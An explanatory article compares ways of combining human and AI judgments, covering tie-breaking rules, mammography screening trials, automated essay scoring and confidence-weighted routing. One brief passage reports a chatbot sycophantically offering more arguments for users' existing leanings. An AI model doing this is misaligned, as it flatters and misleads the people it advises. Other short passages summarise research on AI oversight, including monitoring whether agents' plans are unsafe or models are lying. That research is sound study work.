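Both judges are calibrated. Each gives 50 moles an 80% chance of being malignant, and 40 of them are. Each gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of them are malignant. Each judge is therefore right on 75 of the 100 moles. A clinic that averages their probabilities gets 55% for each of the 20 moles they disagree on, calls all 20 malignant, and is right on only 65 of the 100. Following whichever judge is more confident gives the same accuracy.

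The general proof is similar. If a rule doesn't always follow the same judge, then for each judge there are some probabilities at which the rule's decision differs from that judge's. Peng and colleagues use each of these differences to build a set of cases in which the rule is wrong, then combine the sets.

Calibration fails to prevent this because it describes each judge separately. The dermatologist's 80% is accurate across all the moles given that rating, but not across the subset that the software rates at 30%. A clinic with records of past cases could discover that the moles in this subset were always benign. If it changed its rule to call them benign, it would get 85 moles right, more than either judge.

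Without such records, a clinic could still use the theorem's exception for a judge who is completely certain. It could follow the software's decisions and let the dermatologist overrule them only for obvious mistakes, such as those caused by dried blood. Overruling the software when 95% sure wouldn't guarantee an improvement.

### Choosing from the algorithm's list

When a question has more than two possible answers, software often gives the doctor a shortlist. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models this arrangement. The algorithm ranks all the options and passes on its top few, and the person picks one. In the model, both the algorithm and the person rank the options imperfectly, and rankings with more pairs of options in the wrong order are less likely.

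If the person's and the algorithm's rankings are independent and equally accurate, a shortlist of two always improves on either party alone. When the algorithm ranks the right answer second, the shortlist still includes it, so the person has a chance to choose it. The shortlist also prevents the person from choosing wrong answers that the algorithm has removed.

The result reverses if the person anchors on the algorithm's order. The model represents the strength of anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. The person's ranking scatters around the true order at w = 0 and around the algorithm's order at w = 1. With full anchoring (w = 1), the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone, regardless of the shortlist's length or the person's skill. This is because the person's own knowledge has no effect, so they depart from the algorithm's first choice only at random, and that choice is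 right more often than its second.

With three possible diagnoses and a middling level of accuracy (a parameter of 1 in the model), the person and the algorithm each rank the right diagnosis first 66.5% of the time when working alone. A person who chooses independently from the algorithm's top two is right 69.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a fully anchored person.

Probably nobody is fully anchored, and in simulations with five options, the benefit remained under weak anchoring if the shortlist was short. With strong anchoring, it was sometimes best to pass on only one option, which means letting the algorithm decide. A ranked list seems to carry some risk, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment adopted far more of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw a ranked list. Showing the options in random order, after the doctor has ranked them alone, might keep some of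 the benefit.

Even without anchoring, a less accurate partner is much more useful to a person than to an algorithm. For three options, Donahue and colleagues could guarantee an improvement when the person's accuracy parameter was up to 30% higher than the algorithm's, but only up to about 1% when the algorithm's was higher.

### One adviser, many users

Under either arrangement, a mistake that the software makes consistently can affect patients at every clinic that uses it. A mistake particular to one dermatologist affects only patients at that clinic. Suppose the software always classifies a certain rare melanoma as benign, and dermatologists recognise it 70% of the time. Working alone, dermatologists would miss 30% of these cancers. If the software's advice led them to abandon a correct diagnosis 20% of the time, they would miss 44%. The HCT would miss 51%, because two dermatologists in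 a row would have to recognise the melanoma.

Advice also changes what people contribute as a group. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that people who took advice from one AI became individually more accurate but gave increasingly similar answers and lost some of their "unique human knowledge", the things people know that the AI doesn't. In simulations based on the experiments, groups of advised people were far less effective than groups without AI. Personalising the advice avoided much of the problem. For the clinic, this is a reason to doubt a second opinion from someone who has seen the same software's answer.

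People's answers can become more similar because they are learning the truth. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money. Talking to a chatbot moved the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, so at least some of the convergence was towards the truth.

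In the lung cancer experiment, advice made the trainees' errors less alike. He and colleagues formed simulated committees of three trainees and compared the accuracy of their majority votes with what independent errors would have produced. Without AI, the committees fell 5.1 percentage points short of that benchmark. With advice during the task, the gap shrank to 2.3 points, and the committees' accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.6%. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so it probably removed more of the trainees' shared mistakes than it introduced.

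Still, those committees were no more accurate than the AI alone, at 83.3%. Committees whose members had also trained with the AI reached 88.8%. Trainees who had the AI only during training were individually more accurate than those who never had it, and they shared fewer errors. But their committees' shortfall was larger, at 6.4 points, and majority voting improved their accuracy slightly less (2.3 points instead of 2.7). With only 30 scans, these results depend heavily on which five the AI got wrong.

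Clinics could try to restore variety by buying software from different companies, but the evidence from language models is discouraging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That number somewhat overstates the problem because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcomes are the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would produce correlated errors.

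Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect as people learned what was going to happen. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

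On questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, people already tended to make mistakes on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it compares only five topics. But if models learn human biases from human writing, a person and a model can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

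## What happened when agreement rules were put to use?

Berger and colleagues had to simulate their tie-breakers, so no tie-breaker knew that anyone had disagreed about the case. Many European breast screening programmes use real tie-breakers. Two readers look at every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and their disagreements go to arbitration. If software replaces the second reader, the result is close to an HCT.

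Breast screening differs from the mole clinic in two ways. Fewer than one in 100 women at a typical screening have cancer, so most disagreements concern healthy women. And the people who arbitrate usually know what the earlier readers thought. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the most experienced radiologist settled disagreements and could see both earlier decisions, one of which was sometimes their own. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two original readers meet with a head radiologist to discuss any suspicious case. Even without AI, these programmes don't have the HCT's tie-breaker, who is new to the case and hasn't seen anyone's answer.

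### Replacing the second reader in London

The most detailed test of AI as a second reader comes from two London screening centres. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software on 50,000 women's mammograms, most of them from 2016. Several members of the research team work for Google. The software couldn't process about 9% of the cases, and the analysis covers the remaining 45,602 women.

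The researchers compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used the two original readers' decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. Whenever a centre's rules required arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 examined the case together and agreed on a decision. The pairs arbitrated 8,732 times across both arms. The study did not affect the women's care, and the researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

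One centre arbitrates only disagreements, as an HCT does. The other arbitrates whenever any reader recommends recalling a woman, even if the readers agree, so only a shared "normal" is final without arbitration.

| | Two readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Screen readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
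| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The study was designed to show that the AI arm was no more than 5 percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity. That is a lenient standard, since a 5-point drop in sensitivity would mean 36 more missed cancers in this group. The result was much better than required, with a 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity running from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better.

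The sensitivity is below 50% because the study defined it unusually strictly. Of the 723 cancers, screening had found only 352 at the time. Another 136 were interval cancers, which are found between screenings, usually because of symptoms. The other 235 were found at the next screening, three years later. Warren and colleagues included these later cancers to see whether the software could find them early.

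The AI arm needed half as many screen readings but 53% more arbitrations. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and 22% at the other, which was already arbitrating many more cases. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, the fall works out at about 34% from their own counts. The saving would be even smaller if it included the women whose images the software can't process, because they would still need two readers.

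### The cancers that arbitration lost

Before arbitration, the AI arm looked much better at finding cancers early. The first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the gap narrowed to 8.8% versus 5.9%. For cancers found at the next screening, the figure fell from 34.0% to 8.1% in the AI arm and from 12.8% to 5.5% in the human arm. Of the 371 later cancers in the two groups combined, the AI arm had flagged about 124 before arbitration and 31 after it, while the human arm had flagged 51 before and 21 after.

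The arbitrators knew what the software had concluded. They first looked at the new mammograms and any earlier ones. Then they saw the first reader's notes and the software's marks at the same time, and could tell which was which. Warren and colleagues say the software's findings couldn't be disguised because it draws its marks on the images, and that arbitrators would see the same thing in a real clinic.

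This made the tie-break another form of advice-taking. The arbitrators had advice from a colleague and a machine, and could favour either for reasons unrelated to the mammogram. At the mole clinic, a tie-breaker who always sided with the first dermatologist would reduce the HCT's accuracy from 82.6% to 70%, the first dermatologist's own accuracy, and the clinic would still pay for 38 extra readings per 100 moles. A tie-breaker who always sided with the software would reduce the HCT's accuracy to the software's 80%.

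In the London study, arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening found the other 52.

Some of these decisions were more reasonable than they sound. The researchers could check the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the software had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who found nothing there had judged the mark correctly. In 24, the software had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked both the cancer and places without cancer, and in the last 4 it had marked one of several cancers.

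The arbitrators could also use earlier mammograms, which the software doesn't. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, compared with half of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 12 considered the software unreliable when a woman had earlier mammograms. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so the lack of change is a sensible reason to overrule the software, but it led to the wrong decision for some of these women.

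Arbitration also prevented many needless recalls. Arbitrators dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. After arbitration, about 3 in 100 women without cancer were recalled for more tests, compared with about 12 in 100 if every woman flagged by the first reader or the software had been recalled.

But arbitrators were not good at telling which of the software's less obvious flags were right. The software flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later. Arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or 76%, which is about the same as the 74% of false alarms they overruled. They did far better on the cancers that screening had found at the time, but at least one of the original readers had spotted each of those.

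Hiding the software's answer from the arbitrators would not necessarily have led them to catch the later cancers. The two original readers, working without AI, had together flagged only 51 of the 371. An arbitrator from the same profession who knew nothing about the software would probably see nothing wrong with most of the others. Researchers could test whether knowing the source matters by sending the same disputed mammograms to two groups of arbitrators and telling only one group whether a reader or the software had flagged each one.

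Arbitration is also less consistent than a formula for the HCT suggests. In the human arm, the original screening decisions had led to the diagnosis of 352 cancers, but the new arbitrators dismissed about 26 of them.

Warren and colleagues suggest showing how confident the software is, giving it earlier mammograms, reducing its false marks, and telling readers which of its flags turned out to be cancer. Researchers have proposed the same remedies for people who receive advice, except for the use of earlier mammograms, which would improve the software itself.

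### Simulated gains and a miscalibrated threshold

Leaving the arbitrators out can be misleading, as a companion study shows. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same software on 115,973 women from five screening services, including the two in London. Alone, the software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 95.2%.

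The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader. Reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall, and by slightly more at the others. But the simulation included no real arbitration and counted a cancer as detected once the case was sent to arbitration or further tests. When Warren and colleagues had real arbitrators decide, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, not a significant difference. The two studies cover different sets of women, but most of the simulated gain seems to have depended on arbitrators accepting flags that real arbitrators reject.

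Kelly and colleagues also installed the software at 12 screening sites during the winter of 2023–24, where it ran on 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had chosen its threshold using older mammograms, and this made the software far too sensitive. At one service, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

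At the software's initial threshold, an agreement-based system would quickly overwhelm the arbitrators. The software and the reader would have disagreed about at least 7.5% of women at the first service, whereas the two human readers there had disagreed about 3.9% in the London study. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks. The software's recall rate then fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, while first readers at both recalled 4.7%. The researchers had wanted the software's rate to stay within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, so it was still well over the limit at the second service.

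New equipment was part of the explanation. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed with a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those X-rayed with the model before it. The readers had also changed since 2016 and were recalling fewer healthy women.

This kind of error is easy to notice because the number of disputes jumps before anyone knows which women have cancer. At a small site, though, the jump may take time to recognise, since recall rates varied a lot from week to week. If the software instead started to overlook cancers, it would produce fewer disputes, and the arbitrators would see only a lighter workload.

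### When only the software is suspicious

A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD showed what happens when women are sent for tests because software flagged their mammograms, which neither London study could show. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) followed 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a program made by Lunit each read every mammogram without access to the others' answers. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

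One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. They would have sent 21% more women to the discussion than two radiologists, but 4% fewer women would have been recalled after it. The AI alone, followed by the same discussion, would have found 246 cancers, four fewer than two radiologists, and nearly halved the number of women recalled, from 1,629 to 861. However, most mammograms would not have been read by a human.

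As in London, the people who settled the disagreements could see the AI's score and marks. They could also tell when only the AI had flagged a case, which meant that two colleagues had already found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made them more likely to dismiss the case. If so, the trial's results understate what one radiologist and the AI could find, because only one colleague would have cleared the woman in that arrangement.

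*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of the same trial by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, broke the results down by who or what had raised the suspicion.

| Who was suspicious | Women flagged | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% |
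| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged only by the AI were a third as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by one radiologist, but when recalled, they were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged only by the AI than one flagged only by a colleague.

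The table doesn't quite prove this. Suppose the AI flagged a few obvious cancers and a great many harmless spots. Radiologists who applied the same standard to everyone would then recall very few of the women it flagged and find cancer in many of those they recalled. The trial still has to follow the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and who were sent home after discussion, to find out how many had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the AI may be picking up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Radiologists could overlook such signs without distrusting the AI.

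The third row covers the women on whom two radiologists outvoted the AI. Radiologists recalled 360 of them and found cancer in 9, so people who outvoted the algorithm were usually wrong, as in the six datasets of the majority-vote comparison. In screening, finding 9 cancers may still justify giving 351 women unnecessary tests.

### AI as a third reader

A programme that wants to keep both radiologists can add the software as a third reader. The radiologists can then no longer close a case by agreeing that it is normal if the software disagrees, so the software can catch errors that both of them made.

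*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested an agreement rule with 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If either radiologist or the software flagged a case as suspicious, it went to a consensus meeting, where the software's result was available. Of the 115 cancers, 10 were found only by the software. Adding the software raised the number of cases considered at the meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women recalled from 689 to 838.

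Finding the 10 extra cancers may have helped patients less than finding the average cancer does. Nine were invasive, but all nine had features typical of slow growth, so some might never have caused harm. The software also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The study was too small to show whether the software is worse at finding aggressive cancers.

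A version that requires less reading sends one more reader only the additional cases the AI flags. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a programme that did this after ordinary double reading. Lehnen and colleagues report that a single radiologist reviewed the flagged cases that both original readers had cleared. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and required 4% to 6% more reading work.

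Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the software had replaced one of the two radiologists, averaging over the ten who took part. Their estimate can be compared with the results of the two studies that tested the same replacement.

| Study | Readers | Cases arbitrated or discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (Warren and colleagues) | Two people | 7.6% | 4.2% | 7.6 |
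| | One person and AI | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.8 |
| Stockholm (Dembrower and colleagues) | Two people | 7.4% | 2.9% | 4.5 |
| | One person and AI | 8.9% | 2.8% | 4.7 |
| Germany (Lehnen and colleagues) | Two people | 9.1% | 4.5% | 6.8 |
| | One person and AI | 12.0% | 4.6% | 7.2 |

The figures differ between studies because the programmes screen different women and count cancers differently, but the changes are similar. In each study, replacing one reader with AI created more disputes, left the recall rate nearly unchanged and found slightly more cancers. The increase in cancers found was statistically significant only in the Swedish study, and only barely. There is good evidence that AI can take over one of the two readings without making screening worse, but much less that it makes screening noticeably better, because human arbitrators decide which of the AI's findings to act on.

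### The randomised trial tested something else

The largest gains come from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

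MASAI used AI advice rather than an agreement rule. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains. Most women's mammograms were therefore read by only one radiologist, who made the decision with the AI's advice on the screen. That radiologist was in the same position as an advised dermatologist at the mole clinic, except that the software had already selected the riskiest cases for a second reading.

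Most of the gap between MASAI's sensitivity of 80.5% and the London study's 49.2% comes from how sensitivity was defined, so it does not show that advice works much better than an agreement rule. MASAI divided the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers. The London study also counted cancers found three years later as misses. Without them, its sensitivities would be about 69% with AI and 68% without. Women in England also wait longer between screenings than women in Sweden, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear.

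The gains over double reading are easier to compare than the levels, and MASAI's gain was still larger, at 6.7 points against about 1. But other differences between the studies could explain this. MASAI's radiologists were deciding about real patients, who then had tests that could reveal cancers nobody would otherwise have known about. The London researchers used old mammograms and knew only about cancers that had eventually been found. The two studies also used different software.

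Roughly two-thirds of MASAI's gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer appear afterwards. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. HealthDay (2026) gives the interval cancers as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. If detection had risen as it did but interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%.

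Finding cancers that would never have caused trouble also raises sensitivity, so the drop in interval cancers is better evidence that women benefited. That drop was not statistically significant, but epocrates reports that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, and the position paper describes most of the additional cancers found at screening as clinically important. The reduction in work is clear, with radiologists in the AI group doing 44% fewer screen readings.

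Advice also did well in the German study of AI across 12 screening sites. Lehnen and colleagues report that cancer detection was 17.6% higher when the software assisted radiologists during their first reading, and 9.5% higher when they used it as a third reader. The first estimate is too imprecise to rule out the second, and the study did not assign women to the two groups at random.

These results cast doubt on any simple claim that agreement rules beat advice. The HCT was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, but the screening arrangement with the strongest evidence behind it relies on advice. One reason may be that in MASAI the software's score determined how much human attention each woman got, which happens in neither a plain adviser arrangement nor an HCT. Another is that radiologists who see a mark before they have decided may take it more seriously than arbitrators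 who know that a colleague has already dismissed it. No trial has randomly assigned women to AI as a second reader or AI as an adviser, so the difference could also come from the software or the setting.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, has only just begun. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, and recruitment started in Cambridge in November 2026. It will test at 30 sites whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but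 warns that it won't relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

With so many women, EDITH should be able to detect differences that were too small for the London study. Whether the researchers can explain those differences will depend on what the arbitrators see and whether the researchers record why the arbitrators overrule the software.

### Essay scoring

Testing organisations have used a similar rule for much longer. In 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, began using a program called e-rater to score essays for the GMAT, the business school admission test. Before then, two people scored each essay from 1 to 6. Under the new rule, one person and e-rater scored each essay separately, and if their scores differed by more than a point, a second person scored it.

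Agreement is harder to define for scores than for labels like "benign" and "malignant", because somebody has to decide how close two scores must be to count as agreeing. ETS researchers reported that e-rater and the human scorer differed by more than a point on fewer than 3% of GMAT essays, about as often as two human scorers did. But agreement within a point is easy to reach when most essays get a middling score. A program that gave every essay a 4 would be within a point of every 3, 4 and 5.

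ETS later chose a stricter rule for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. In 2012 Ramineni and colleagues described a threshold of half a point, with e-rater's score used only as a check. If the two scores were close enough, the person's score stood. Otherwise, another person read the essay. E-rater's score never counted toward the result, so unlike in an HCT, the software and the second person could not together overrule the first.

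The human scorer protects the test against essays written to fool the program. For *Stumping e-rater*, a 2001 report, Powers and colleagues invited people to write such essays. One person wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score from the program. A human scorer would notice the repetition and give the essay a low score, and the disagreement would bring in a second human scorer.

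The rule helps less when the program makes small errors in a consistent direction. In 2012 Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found that e-rater tended to give higher scores than people to essays by test-takers from mainland China, and lower scores to essays by African Americans. A difference of a third of a point on each essay would rarely trigger a second reading under either threshold. If the program's score counts towards the result, as it did on the GMAT, the bias enters the final scores while the agreement rate still looks excellent.

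## Are there better ways to combine two independent judgments?

The essay-scoring rules measured how far apart two scores were, but an HCT for yes-or-no questions does not use either party's confidence. If both parties report their confidence, a formula can settle many disagreements without consulting a second dermatologist.

### Weighing answers by confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, build such a formula with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. For the mole clinic it would be:

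evidence = b + wH·xH + wM·xM

probability of "malignant" = 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence))

Here xH is the dermatologist's confidence, with a plus sign for "malignant" and a minus sign for "benign", and xM is the software's confidence, signed the same way. The constant b and the weights wH and wM come from past cases with known answers. A party whose confident answers have usually been right gets a large weight.

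Suppose the dermatologist answers "benign" with 90% confidence and the software returns "malignant" with 60%. It is convenient to express confidence as log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so that 90% becomes 2.2 and 60% becomes 0.4. If both percentages are accurate, errors are independent and half of all moles are malignant, the correct weights are 1 and the constant is 0. The evidence is then −2.2 + 0.4 = −1.8, which means a 14% chance that the mole is malignant. The confident dermatologist has outweighed the hesitant software, whereas an HCT would have called in a colleague. (A real clinic might well remove a mole with a 14% chance of being cancer, and could set its cut-off below 50% for that reason.)

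The stated percentages don't have to be accurate, because the regression can rescale them. If dermatologists who claim 90% are right only 60% of the time, a weight of about 0.18 shrinks their log-odds from 2.2 to 0.4, and the same disagreement becomes an even split. But rescaling can make confidence useful only if people are right more often when they are more confident. A single weight for all dermatologists also gives a habitual exaggerator more influence than a careful colleague.

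Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on 171 neuroscientists, who saw two versions of a study's abstract and had to pick the one with the real results. The neuroscientists were right 63% of the time when their confidence was low, 67% when it was moderate and 82% when it was high. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 did the same task more accurately, but adding a person still improved every combination of models. When the researchers ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

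The researchers had avoided the best models and the abstracts people found hardest, because a person has little to add to a much better partner. The result still makes sense, because with two judges, a yes-or-no question and no information about confidence, a formula of this kind can do little better than follow the judge with the better record. At the clinic, that would mean following the software and being right 80% of the time.

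Suppose instead that the software's confidence is high on half of the moles, where it is right 95% of the time, and low on the other half, where it is right 65% of the time. Dermatologists are also confident about half of the moles, and are right on 85% of those and 55% of the rest. The averages are still 80% and 70%. If the software's errors and confidence levels are independent of the dermatologists', the formula picks the dermatologist's answer in a disagreement only when the dermatologist is confident and the software's confidence is low. It is right on 85% of moles, compared with 82.6% for the HCT, and never needs a second dermatologist.

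### When a weaker algorithm helps more than a second person

That 85% depends on the two judgments being independent. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examined independence with 145 people and five image-recognition programs. Both sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as cats, clocks and boats. The paper's model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for every category, and estimates how strongly two judges' scores correlate once the right answer is taken into account. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, but only about 0.4 between a person and a program.

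A second person therefore repeats many of the first one's mistakes, and a program can add more even if it is less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much less accurate it can be. Let a1 and a2 measure how well each judge separates right categories from wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both judges' scores vary by the same amount, which we can set to 1, the strength of the pair is:

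√[(a1² + a2² − 2ρ·a1·a2) / (1 − ρ²)]

For yes-or-no questions about moles, the formula implies that two dermatologists who are each 70% accurate would together reach only 71.5%. Replacing the second dermatologist with software that is 66% accurate would give the same result. One dermatologist and the clinic's actual software, which is 80% accurate, would reach 80.7%. If the correlation between them were zero instead of 0.4, they would reach 83.9%, so even a correlation of 0.4 removes most of the gain over using the software alone.

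In the experiment, a person paired with a program outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate.

In the same experiment, a person and a program together were right 63.6% of the time on the most distorted photographs when the model used only their answers. Adding the person's confidence rating (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, and adding the program's confidence as well raised it to 72.2%. This is an easy improvement, since asking for a rating takes almost no effort. It may not carry over to other formulas, though, because Yáñez and colleagues found no benefit from confidence when they applied their simpler method to the same photographs.

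### Pooling ranked diagnoses

When a diagnosis could be any of thousands of diseases, two independent judges will often name different ones. An agreement rule would then send a large share of cases to a tie-breaker, who might name a third disease. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled ranked lists of diagnoses instead. They used 40,762 lists from physicians for 2,133 written cases on an online platform, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

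Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the physician or model that listed it. With equal weights, a disease that three judges all rank second gets 1.5 points and beats their three different first choices, which get 1 point each. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so all of them shared one weight.

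The combined physician and model lists were more accurate than those of individual physicians, individual models, groups of physicians or groups of models. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding physicians still improved the result because they and the models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it.

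These models are now old. In the more recent kidney trial, GPT-5 was right about twice as often as unaided doctors, so doctors would have fewer of its errors to correct. Zöller and colleagues also used lists that physicians had already submitted, so nobody has yet shown that a hospital could collect and combine such lists in time to treat a patient.

### Sending each case to one judge

All of these methods need a person to look at every case. Routing, which computer scientists also call deferral, instead sends each case to whichever judge is expected to be more accurate. In its simplest form, the algorithm decides the cases where its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest. This saves time, but nobody knows how confident the person would have been about the cases they never see.

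With the confidence levels assumed above and independent errors, the clinic would have these options:

| Method | Accuracy | Dermatologists per mole |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 80% | 0 |
| HCT on every mole | 82.6% | 1.38 |
| Answers weighed by confidence on every mole | 85% | 1.00 |
| Low-confidence moles go to one dermatologist, who decides | 82.5% | 0.50 |
| Low-confidence moles go to one dermatologist, answers weighed by confidence | 85% | 0.50 |
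| Low-confidence moles go to an HCT | 85.7% | 0.72 |

Routing nearly matches the full HCT with about a third of the human work. The full HCT does badly on moles where the software's confidence is high, because two dermatologists sometimes outvote software that is right 95% of the time. Using the HCT only on the other moles avoids this, takes less human work, and is more accurate than using it on every mole.

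Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* found that routing can work with real people. The researchers tested it on checking 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common answer, and used the share of runs that gave this answer as the confidence score. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or less. A majority vote of people was right on 71.3% of those 280, and using that vote in place of the AI's answer on them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

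The researchers picked a cut-off that did well on these same sentences, which slightly overstates the result, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone. Each sentence had about 5.5 human ratings, so this routing also used more people than the clinic's version.

They then tested whether AI assistance would help people with the 280 difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's judgment and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found helped when the AI was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and did no harm when it was wrong. Routing with this kind of help reached 91.3% accuracy.

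Some of the last two points may have come from practice, because the unassisted people in that comparison had already done the task. In a later round, the routed system reached 90.3% with practised people working without help. By then the search results no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output made people perform worse.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from a broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. A router that always picked the right answer when either the committee or Claude had given it would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best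 routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

Sonnet's confidence scores contained some information about which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The software in the clinic example would do equally well. But the example is more optimistic in assuming that errors are independent, since Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and the AI's.

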